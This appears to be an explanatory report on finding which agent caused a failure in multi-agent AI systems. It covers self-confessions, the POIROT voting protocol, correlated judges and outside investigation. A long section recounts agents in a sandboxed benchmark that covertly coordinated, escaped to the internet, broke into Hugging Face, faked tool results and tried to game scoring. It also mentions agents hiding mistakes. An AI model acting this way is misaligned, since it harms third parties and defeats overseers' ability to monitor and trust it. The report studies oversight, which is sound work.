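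Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to report on its own work better than an outside monitor can, because it can draw on internal activity that never appears in the written trace. They haven't yet tested whether models' confessions are more accurate about their own actions than about another model's. They also warn that a model may honestly answer what it is asked in a confession but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

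### How much weight to give a self-report

A confession takes one extra output from a model that already has the case in front of it, and it can be ready before the order reaches the pharmacist. Suppose that 1% of orders are wrong, and that the dosing agent admits a problem in 60% of the wrong orders and in 2% of the correct ones. The hospital would get about five admissions a day among 200 orders:

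| Dosing agent's report | Chance that the order is wrong |
|---|---|
| Admits a problem | 23% |
| Reports no problem | 0.4% |

When the agent admits an error in an order, the probability that the order contains one is 23 times what it was before the admission, so checking it is worth a pharmacist's time. The 0.4% chance of error in the other orders is an average over all kinds of mistake, and is too optimistic for mistakes the agent can't recognise. If the agent never admits a certain kind of mistake, a report of no problem leaves the chance of that mistake essentially unchanged. The same is true of mistakes it recognises but has learned to hide, perhaps because its training rewarded reports of success.

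Thursday's overdose may well be the kind of mistake the agent can't recognise. If nobody told the dosing agent to check dates, it could check each of its instructions and truthfully report that it had followed them all. The hospital should therefore send orders where the agent reports a mistake to a pharmacist first, without relaxing the checks on the rest.

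## Agents that vote on which of them caused the failure

An agent's report on itself is weakest for mistakes the agent can't recognise, but another agent in the same system may notice them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues rely on this in POIROT (Phased Oversight via Introspection, Review and Opinion Tallying), a protocol in which the agents in a failed run vote on what caused the failure.

The argument against a single outside evaluator is clearest in a trading system with twelve agents. Its history contains market data, financial statements, news and long debates, and a model reading all of it can easily miss the one line that matters. If the agents vote instead, each needs to read only the messages it sent or received, and nobody has to design an expert evaluator for each new kind of system.

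### The five phases

One of the systems they tested is RehabTeam, a simulated clinic for children with cerebral palsy who practise walking with a cable-driven robot. Language-model agents play the diagnosis doctor, the chief of rehabilitation and the physiotherapist, and the patients are invented. After a session has gone wrong, the protocol runs as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the system and lists the components where a fault could start. For RehabTeam, these are the three agents, the robot, the patient, the parent and the communication channels. The model also describes what a fault in each would look like in the log.
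2. Each agent rereads its own part of the log and writes a report. It states whether its output matched the data it had, what seemed wrong with other agents, and whom it suspects. It may suspect nobody.
3. The agents read a summary of all the reports, including a list of the components that more than one agent suspects. They then question one another, with a limit of eight model calls per agent.
4. Each agent votes in private. A vote is a row of zeros and ones, one for each component, so it can name several components or none.
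5. The software adds up the votes and marks the components with the highest scores.

### Adding up the votes

The votes have unequal weights, because the researchers assumed that an agent knows its own part best. Let N be the number of components, and let d be the number of places where a vote differs from one in which the agent accuses only itself. The weight of the vote is

w = 0.25 + ½ (1 − d/N)

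An agent that accuses only itself has d = 0 and a weight of 0.75. If it instead accuses only one other component, d = 2, because the vote omits the agent and adds the other component. A component's score is the sum of the weights of all votes that name it.

Suppose the robot has reported a false sensor reading, and the three agents vote like this:

| Voter | Accuses | d | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
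| Doctor | Robot | 2 | 0.607 |
| Chief | Robot and doctor | 3 | 0.536 |
| Physiotherapist | Robot and itself | 1 | 0.679 |

The robot scores 1.82, the physiotherapist 0.68, the doctor 0.54 and the other four components zero. The software then marks the k highest scorers as at fault, where k is the number of components that were really at fault. It marks only the robot if k is 1, the robot and the physiotherapist if k is 2, and all three if k is 3. The verdict therefore depends on k, which someone investigating a real failure wouldn't know.

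In this example, the weights matter only when k is 2, because with equal weights the physiotherapist and the doctor would tie. In the experiments, switching to equal weights changed no verdict, so a plain count would do just as well. With seven components, naming one more component lowers a vote's weight by only 0.071, so the weights can reverse the order of two components only when their vote counts are almost equal.

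### Three sets of failures

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the protocol on 121 of the short logs in Who&When, the collection of failures that human experts labelled. Each log comes from a system of two to four agents, one of which was at fault.

The other two sets form a new benchmark, BLAME (Benchmark for Localising Agent Malfunctions Effectively), for which the researchers injected the faults themselves. RehabTeam has five:

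- the doctor reports the patient's pain as 1 out of 10 when it is 3.5, and rejects the plan that suits the patient;
- the chief picks the right plan but prescribes it at too high an intensity;
- the physiotherapist cites selected studies to justify too many sessions;
- the robot reports a sensory deficit that doesn't fit the patient's ability to walk;
- the parent presses the team to exceed the permitted number of sessions.

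The researchers injected each fault alone, then nine pairs, then all five together, with ten runs of each scenario.

The second part of BLAME uses TradingAgents, an existing system in which twelve agents analyse real financial data, argue for and against an investment, weigh the risks and decide. The list of possible fault sources has 15 entries. Each run contains one of six faults, with 17 runs per fault. In one fault, the News Analyst invents a corporate scandal. In another, the Safe Analyst, whose job is to urge caution, argues for the largest possible investment.

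For comparison, a single evaluator based on the same language model read the whole log once. An answer counted as correct only if it named every faulty component and no others. Neither the agents nor the evaluator was given the task's correct outcome.

### What each phase contributes

The researchers ran four versions of the protocol, which differ only in what an agent has seen before it votes. The table gives the percentage of failures that each version attributed correctly:

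| Test and model | Single evaluator | Vote from the log | Vote after own report | Vote after reading all reports | Vote after questioning peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31 | 60 | 55 | 58 | 58 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 120B | 40 | 52 | 48 | 50 | 54 |
| Who&When, GPT-OSS 20B | 36 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| RehabTeam, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 | 32 | 63 | 58 | 42 |
| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 120B | 32 | 41 | 47 | 45 | 29 |
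| RehabTeam, GPT-OSS 20B | 13 | 29 | 31 | 32 | 19 |
| Trading, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | 83 | 85 | 36 | 67 |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 67 | 83 | 34 | 48 |
| Trading, GPT-OSS 20B | 40 | 37 | 67 | 54 | 50 |

Only the version in which each agent writes its own report and then votes beats the single evaluator in all nine rows. In trading with DeepSeek, it scores 85.3%, compared with 53.9% for the single evaluator. The advantage is statistically clear in every row except Who&When with GPT-OSS 120B.

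Writing a report before voting helped most in RehabTeam with DeepSeek, where accuracy rose from 32% to 63%. In trading, the models that had done worse without a report gained more. GPT-OSS 20B named an average of 7.6 of the 15 components when it voted on trading sessions directly from the log, but only 0.5 after writing a report. With a report, more than half of its votes were empty, and most of the others named only the culprit. Empty votes add nothing to any score, so the few accurate votes decided the result.

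With DeepSeek, the reports also revealed faults outside the three RehabTeam agents. The number of correct attributions in ten runs rose from 0 to 10 for the parent's fault and from 1 to 10 for the robot's, but fell from 7 to 3 for the doctor's. The reports made no clear difference on Who&When, where the logs are short.

In trading, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for two of the models when agents read everyone's reports before voting. Having agents then question their peers recovered part of that loss, but left those two models 19 and 35 points below the version without sharing. In RehabTeam, the questioning itself lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points with every model, because it led agents to accuse components that had worked correctly.

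### Herding around a harmless anomaly

In the trading sessions, the data feed supplies company results for quarters after the date of the simulated decision. This is unrelated to the injected faults, but most of the agents' reports mention it because it looks alarming.

An agent that votes without seeing its peers' suspicions usually names the component whose error it considers most serious, and in most runs that component did cause the failure. If the agent first reads that its peers suspect the Fundamentals Analyst agent, it still names its own suspect but adds the Fundamentals Analyst to its vote.

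Suppose the Safe Analyst is at fault. When the agents vote independently, four of the twelve name it, one names the Fundamentals Analyst, and seven name nobody. After reading the reports, the four name both, and the other eight name the Fundamentals Analyst. The vote now favors the wrong component by twelve to four, even though the four agents that named the Safe Analyst still do.

With DeepSeek, the agents' verdict was the Fundamentals Analyst in 16 or 17 of the 17 runs for each of four faults it had no part in. With GPT-OSS 120B, agents added an innocent component to 82% of their votes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare this to an informational cascade, in which people drop their own judgement because others seem to agree on something else. But the agents kept their own judgement and hedged, which makes the conformity harder to spot in any single vote.

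The collapse comes from one anomaly in one test system, and the summary made it worse by listing the components that several agents suspected. The researchers propose repeating the test with a clean data feed, without that list, or with an instruction to name a single root cause. They also suggest dividing each vote by the number of components it names. That might help less than it seems, because a vote that names both the culprit and the Fundamentals Analyst would still support both equally.

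A hospital's records also contain many harmless anomalies, such as duplicate entries or a weight in the wrong unit that someone has already corrected. If the hospital's agents discuss a failure before they vote, they may well agree to blame the oddest thing in the record, even if it was harmless.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and correlated votes

Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result, explains why independent votes are valuable. In the version given in *Bridging Dependence* (2026), an odd number of voters choose independently between two answers, and each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority's accuracy then increases with the number of voters and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%.

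The margin of a particular vote also matters. If each voter is right with probability p and the majority leads by m votes, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right as

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵐ)

If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous verdict is 93% likely to be right, but a two-to-one verdict is only 70% likely to be right, the same as a single vote. The hospital has three agents, so it should look at how they voted as well as the verdict.

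POIROT's setting differs from the theorem's because its agents choose among many components and may abstain. The group can therefore be right even when most of its members aren't, as long as the wrong votes are spread across different components. In the trading task with GPT-OSS 120B, 41% of the independent votes named exactly the culprit, and the group verdict was right in 83% of runs.

When the voters tend to make the same mistakes, extra votes add little. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth as

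n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In that study, language models checked product labels for online shops. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Applied to panels of other sizes, the formula gives:

| Voters | No correlation | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.34 | ρ = 0.53 |
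|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

When the correlation between voters is 0.53, a hundred of them are hardly more useful than twelve. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit from the variance of the share of correct votes. As the number of voters grows, that variance falls towards p(1 − p)ρ, where p is as before and ρ is the correlation, so it can approach zero only if ρ is zero.

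Two other studies of language-model judges found similar losses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Independent errors would have led to fewer than one such item, on average, in the whole set. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

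The judges in these studies probably overlapped more in what they read than the agents in POIROT, each of which sees a different part of the log. That should make the agents' errors less alike, although all the agents in a run used the same language model, which should have the opposite effect. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report how often the agents voted unanimously, which isn't the same as the correlation of their errors but rises and falls with it. Sharing the reports raised unanimity in all nine rows. It ranged from 0% to 39% of cases before sharing and from 30% to 79% after.

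On Who&When with GPT-OSS 120B, the effect appears without any misleading anomaly. After sharing, individual agents' votes were exactly correct 36% of the time, up from 20%. But unanimity tripled, and the group's accuracy rose only from 48% to 50%.

### Who knew the number of culprits

The tally received k, the true number of faulty components, but the evaluator did not. Its instructions ask which component or components originated the fault, without a number. This gave the evaluator far more ways to be wrong:

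| Test | Answers open to the evaluator | Verdicts open to the tally |
|---|---|---|
| RehabTeam, one fault | 128 | 7 |
| RehabTeam, two or five faults | 128 | 21 |
| Trading | 32,768 | 15 |

An agent that names the culprit and one innocent component can still help the group reach the right verdict, but the same answer from the evaluator counts as a failure. In the trading tests with DeepSeek, no agent's votes after questioning were exactly right more than 8% of the time. The group still scored 67% because the software kept only the top component. An evaluator that answered as the agents did would have scored at most 8%.

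Knowing k can't by itself explain the group's success, because a random choice among 15 components would be right in 7% of the trading runs and the independent vote was right in up to 85%. But it may explain much of the gap between the group and the evaluator. GPT-OSS 120B, acting as the evaluator, failed in 68 trading runs and named the Fundamentals Analyst in all of them. If it also named the component actually at fault in some of those runs, an instruction to choose only one might have led it to the right answer there.

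The Who&When result looks particularly doubtful. There were two agents in 23 of the cases, three in 89 and four in 9, so picking an agent at random would be right 36% of the time. The DeepSeek evaluator was right 30.6% of the time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report 21.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the page for their software library, from an earlier test on nearly the same cases. A capable model is unlikely to do worse than random guessing at this task, so many of these answers probably named several components or none.

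Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, report much better results for a single evaluator on the short Who&When logs. The whole-log method, in which the model has to name an agent, was right in 53.0% of cases when the model wasn't given the correct answer to the task. This is close to the 55.4% that POIROT's independent vote achieved with DeepSeek, a newer model. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, but it suggests that most of POIROT's 25-point lead on this collection could disappear against an evaluator told that one agent was at fault.

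The evaluator prompt in POIROT's appendix also describes the log as a "trading decision session", which is correct for only one of the three tests. If the other two tests used the same wording, it would have put the evaluator at a further disadvantage.

### Do the voters need to be insiders?

POIROT's central claim is that the agents that did a task can explain why it failed. On Who&When, however, the voters had not done the task. The logs are the same for every model and date from 2025, before DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came out in September 2026. The model received an agent's role and that agent's part of the log, then voted as if it were that agent.

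Even in a system's own runs, an agent questioned after the session has only the text it is given. In POIROT, that text is the agent's instructions and messages. An outsider using the same model, instructions and messages would do the same computation, so the benefit may come from having several readers each read a short text and then pooling their answers.

A panel of outside evaluators at the same cost as the agents' vote would test this, but the researchers ran the evaluator only once per case. On Who&When, a single evaluator was exactly right in 31% to 40% of cases, compared with about 20% of the agents' independent votes. Adding up the votes from several evaluator runs, given the number of culprits, might therefore work as well as the agents' vote or better.

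Banerjee and colleagues' own method, ECHO, is such a panel. Three outside analysts, all based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge the same failure without seeing one another's answers. Their instructions differ, so one might require firm proof before blaming an agent while another looks for patterns across the run. ECHO weights each vote by the analyst's stated confidence, ignores votes with very low confidence, and requests a further review if the analysts' confidence differs widely.

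Banerjee and colleagues report that ECHO, without being given the correct answer, found the right agent in 67.2% of cases on the short Who&When logs, more than any version of POIROT. It also found the exact step in 27.2% of cases, while POIROT doesn't identify steps. On longer logs, ECHO used about three times as many tokens as the whole-log method. ECHO and POIROT were tested with different models, so these results don't settle which design is better, but they show that voters can do well without having taken part in the task.

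*CockpitHAT* (2026) proposes an outside panel for systems of agents in vehicle cockpits. The panel has three general analysts and one safety analyst, which must always be present. Votes can count for more when a failure is more dangerous, on a scale based on ISO 26262, the safety standard for road-vehicle electronics. The design keeps the severity estimate separate from the vote, because otherwise the safety analyst could increase its own influence by predicting a more severe hazard. It also caps the weight of any one analyst. Weighting votes by danger is a reasonable way to avoid missing a brake fault, but a dangerous failure is no easier to attribute than a harmless one, so a heavier vote could be wrong just as easily as a lighter one.

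No independent team seems to have repeated the POIROT experiments yet. A useful replication would tell either both sides or neither how many culprits there are, and would include an outside panel that reads the same partial logs.

### Faults the agents missed

Combined faults remained hard to attribute. With independent votes, agents using DeepSeek correctly attributed 86% of single RehabTeam faults but only 52% of combined ones, even though the tally was given the number of faults. The figures were 64% and 38% with GPT-OSS 120B, and 58% and 17% with GPT-OSS 20B. No model ever identified the combination of physiotherapist and robot from independent votes. The single evaluator did worse, correctly attributing 4% to 19% of combined faults.

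Under exact scoring, if the doctor understates the pain and the chief accepts the figure without question, a vote for both counts as wrong when the researchers injected only the doctor's fault. This is why In and colleagues object to benchmarks that recognise only one cause per failure. The software library can miss causes because it returns only the top-scoring component or a tie. After Thursday's overdose, it would probably name only one of the feed, the dosing agent and the pharmacist, and the hospital would have to read the individual votes to find the others.

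The hardest fault to identify was an agent undermining its own role. The Bull Researcher is supposed to make the best case for investing, but in the faulty runs it filled that supposed case with risks and reservations. The full protocol identified the Bull Researcher in 3 of 51 runs, the independent vote in 6, and the single evaluator in 2. Nothing in its text is false, and caution is normal in a trading firm, so the other agents have little to object to.

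The agents and the evaluator also tended to miss different faults. In RehabTeam, the evaluator almost never blamed the doctor, who comes first in the chain of work. Of the 180 runs that involved the doctor, it found the exact set of faults in 3, while the full protocol did so in 45. But with GPT-OSS 120B, the agents seldom blamed the parent, and the evaluator was much better at catching the parent's faults. The parent is the only human who takes an active part in the sessions, so a hospital should check whether its agents ever accuse the pharmacist.

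Injected faults may be easier to recognise than natural ones. The invented scandal in the trading test was described as "the most devastating of a generation", so an agent with access to the real news could easily spot it. On Who&When, where the failures occurred naturally, the independent vote was right in only 48% to 55% of cases, compared with 36% for guessing.

Thursday's overdose shows another limit of voting from partial logs. Only the dosing agent called the laboratory feed, so only it received the date of the kidney value. The record agent and the ordering agent would find nothing wrong in their own messages and would probably cast empty votes. The verdict would then depend on the agent that had already overlooked the date. An outside evaluator with the whole trace would at least have the date. Pooling votes helps only when more than one voter has seen the evidence. If the hospital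 shares more of the log for this reason, it should still keep the agents from seeing each other's opinions until they have voted.

### Cost and timing

Asking every agent for a report and a vote takes much more computation than asking one evaluator, because each agent reads its part of the log twice. Average token use per case with DeepSeek was:

| Method | RehabTeam, 3 agents | Trading, 12 agents |
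|---|---|---|
| Single evaluator | 27,000 | 40,000 |
| Vote from the log | 24,000 | 270,000 |
| Vote after own report | 126,000 | 583,000 |
| Full protocol | 252,000 | 3,320,000 |

Across all three models, the version with independent reports used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the evaluator in these two systems, and the full protocol used 9 to 111 times as many. In RehabTeam with DeepSeek, voting straight from the log used slightly fewer tokens than the evaluator and was right nearly twice as often. In trading with the same model, adding the reports doubled the computation and gained two points, which could easily be chance. A team could therefore start by voting straight from the log and add reports only if they improve accuracy on its own failures.

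The extra computation hardly matters if a hospital uses the protocol only after a failure. At 200 orders a day and a 1% failure rate, it would investigate two orders a day and use about 250,000 tokens, if its agents behave like those in RehabTeam. Running the protocol on every order would take about 25 million tokens a day.

The hospital would need to do that if it wanted the vote to protect patients, because POIROT starts only after the session has ended. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues want to adapt it to run during a session. Their tests provide little evidence of how that would work, since every session contained a fault and the agents were told in their instructions that something had gone wrong. On a normal day, 198 of the hospital's 200 orders would be correct, and nobody has measured how often the agents would blame one of the group for a correct order.

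## Investigation by people outside the system

The hospital's agents can attribute a failure to the feed, one another or the pharmacist, but not to the manager who gave one pharmacist 200 orders a day to approve or the supplier that skipped a test to meet a deadline, because neither appears in the agents' messages. An outside investigator can interview both. An outsider also has less reason to protect the hospital or its supplier, and can warn other hospitals that use the same feed.

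Gilpin tested her explanations on the 2018 crash in Tempe, and her reconstruction identified the car's vision system as unreliable. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, identified causes that comparing the camera with the lidar could not have revealed. It concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its drivers and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests as contributing factors.

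### The aviation model

Countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The annex makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation and excludes assigning blame or liability. The investigating authority is separate from the aviation regulator, whose own rules may have contributed to the accident. Manufacturers and airlines still take part because investigators need their knowledge. In investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board, they can send engineers but not lawyers or insurers, and the board reaches its own conclusions.

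American law also bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, but they must prove their case with other evidence. The ban gives engineers less reason to hide design mistakes from investigators.

A separate programme, run by NASA since 1976, collects confidential reports of near misses and unsafe conditions from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA runs the programme because pilots would be reluctant to report their own mistakes to the regulator, which can suspend their licences.

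### Adapting the model to health care

Unlike air accidents, which are rare and hard to miss, failures of a hospital's AI system may happen every day without anyone noticing. The University of York's *Autonomous incidents* describes a project on how health services could learn from such failures. The researchers are working on an invented case with the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care services in England. They expect the case to involve medical imaging, for example an AI system that misses a diagnosis in many patients.

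The project has four stages. First, the team develops the case, including its technical, organisational and regulatory causes. Second, it identifies the earlier events that someone should have reported, and the data that developers, hospitals, regulators and investigators would each need. Third, the participants simulate the whole investigation. Fourth, they define the roles and organisations that a permanent system would require.

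The published results cover only the early work on types of incident and the imaging case, so there is no evidence yet on which form of investigation works best. The hospital could still use a rehearsal to find out whether the laboratory would release its logs after a real failure.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a code, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and gained internet access through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

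OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face published its own account. OpenAI also invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their findings are in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

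OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and how well the company had investigated.

The outside investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that the investigators couldn't question because OpenAI had shut it down. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

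#### Tracing messages to agents

By their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agents that wrote only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and found the agents that wrote about a quarter of them.

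OpenAI then supplied a broader set of almost 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main board. The investigators repeated their test with 100 new messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The investigators identified 99 of 100 authors, so the agents in the set very probably wrote at least 95% of the messages. However, many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimate that they had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

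They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They didn't learn until the third visit that some agents had faked the results of their own tool calls. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have published a report based on a minority of the relevant activity.

#### Why the agents took part

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, which would be about 270 to 360. That is more than 198, so either their estimate is too high or some of the answers that OpenAI counted as correct came from cheating.

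The agents soon found a way to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Much of the attack was an attempt to learn about a check that didn't exist. A vote among the agents would probably not have revealed this mistake, because so many of them shared it, and finding it took someone who knew how OpenAI had set up the test.

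The accounts differ on the agents' main motive. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scoring program, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions. In a July article on Hugging Face's account, Fortune (2026) had also reported that the agents were looking for answers in the company's datasets.

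The difference may be partly one of emphasis. Wijk and colleagues note that the two motives were often hard to separate, and they didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The difference still matters for prevention, because moving the answers to a safer place wouldn't stop agents that were looking for information about the scoring. Removing the impossible tasks would weaken both motives.

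#### Altered transcripts

The accounts also differ on whether the agents altered the records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its scoring programs and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, or about 7%. OpenAI may be referring to different logs, but neither report resolves the discrepancy. The outside investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it wasn't part of the agreed scope.

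All the faked results the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They found no sign that an agent had managed to change earlier entries in its transcript, but they can't rule out better-hidden changes.

#### What the investigators could not determine

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including some of the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Since these agents probably had no chance to submit their answers, it's also unclear whether their cheating would have worked.

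Another weakness of the analysis is that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. It also described an agent's disguised attempt to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators saw no evidence that the model lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Another company's model might have made different mistakes, but OpenAI would have had to share its transcripts with a competitor's model.

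#### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside report, and it limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise in the report. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. An accident investigator with a legal right of access has less reason to worry about this because they don't need an invitation.

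A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wants neutral investigators to have editorial independence and the same access as the NTSB, and suggests requiring this by law for sufficiently severe incidents.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants future investigations to go further by examining whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation first.

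### Missed warnings and late discovery

Because the outside investigation excluded training and OpenAI's response, the public account of those causes comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round a missing or blocked tool, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. It also describes several warnings before the attack:

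| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator access to the package store |
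| 7 July | The tests resume after OpenAI has rebuilt the store |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, monitoring detected the activity and staff correctly identified its source. The failure was in what OpenAI did with that information, so a better method for attributing failures to agents would not have fixed it. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the significance of the message board in early July, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company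 missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company expanded that monitoring after the incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of failure.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved. The delay was longer for the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access occurred in June, was discovered in August, and was reported to the government only in September. An organisation can't protect its users or preserve its own logs for an investigation until it knows about an incident.

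### Duties to monitor and report

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the national authority. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they should take effect when the postponed rules for those systems do, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

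A provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is 2 days for a widespread breach of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider also has to investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes.

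These deadlines limit how long a provider can wait to report an incident after learning of it, but they don't help if nobody notices the incident. Most serious incidents under the Act involve actual harm, such as death or serious injury. If the pharmacist had refused Thursday's order, the hospital would have had a useful near miss but probably nothing to report under Article 73. For AI systems that are medical devices, the Act limits this reporting duty to violations of fundamental rights, because the medical-device rules already require manufacturers to report serious incidents.

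Some AI developers have pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. These evaluators could be present before anything goes wrong, but a developer can back out of a pledge more easily than a legal duty.

### Combining outside audit with built-in attribution

The main objection to outside investigators is that they arrive late and depend on the developer's records. In the Hugging Face case, they began more than two weeks after the break-in and at first had transcripts of only a minority of the relevant activity. By contrast, an agent that reports a fault during a run could prevent harm.

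Supporters of outside investigation can reply that the agents in this case reported nothing. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none alerted anyone. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. But many agents had written openly in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so the system's records were valuable evidence even without a report.

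Built-in attribution can also favor whoever designs it. A supplier could leave its own data feed off the list of possible causes, and the agents would then have to attribute a failure to one of the remaining components. An outside investigator can object that the list is incomplete.

Each objection calls for a different combination:

| Objection | Combination | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders arrive late | Built-in alarms go to an embedded evaluator as well as the developer | The evaluator may have no authority to stop the run |
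| The developer selects the records | The system deposits a hash of every run with an outsider, who chooses which runs to examine | Events that the system never logged |
| Agents alter the records | A program that the agents can't access writes the log | An agent may break into that program |
| The agents share a false belief | An outsider compares their reports with how the system was really set up | Nobody may have documented the set-up |
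| The auditor's model makes the same mistakes as the agents | A different company's model reads the trace, and people check a random sample | Some mistakes are common to all models |
| The cause lies in training, staffing or deadlines | Investigators have a legal right to records and interviews, and staff can report in confidence | Staff may not recognise the cause |

The hospital could use its agents' votes as a quick first finding on each failure and have an outsider check some of the findings. Two failures a day would produce about 60 findings a month. If the outsider re-examines ten of these at random, and 30% of the agents' findings are wrong, the sample has a 97% chance of containing at least one wrong finding.

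If all ten findings are right, the hospital can rule out only an error rate above about 26%. After six months with no errors in 60 cases, the upper limit would fall to about 5%. The outsider should also investigate every case of serious harm, but keep those cases out of the calculation because they aren't a random sample. The outsider should reach a conclusion on each case before seeing the votes, because agents that read one another's suspicions often added them to their own, and a human investigator might do the same.
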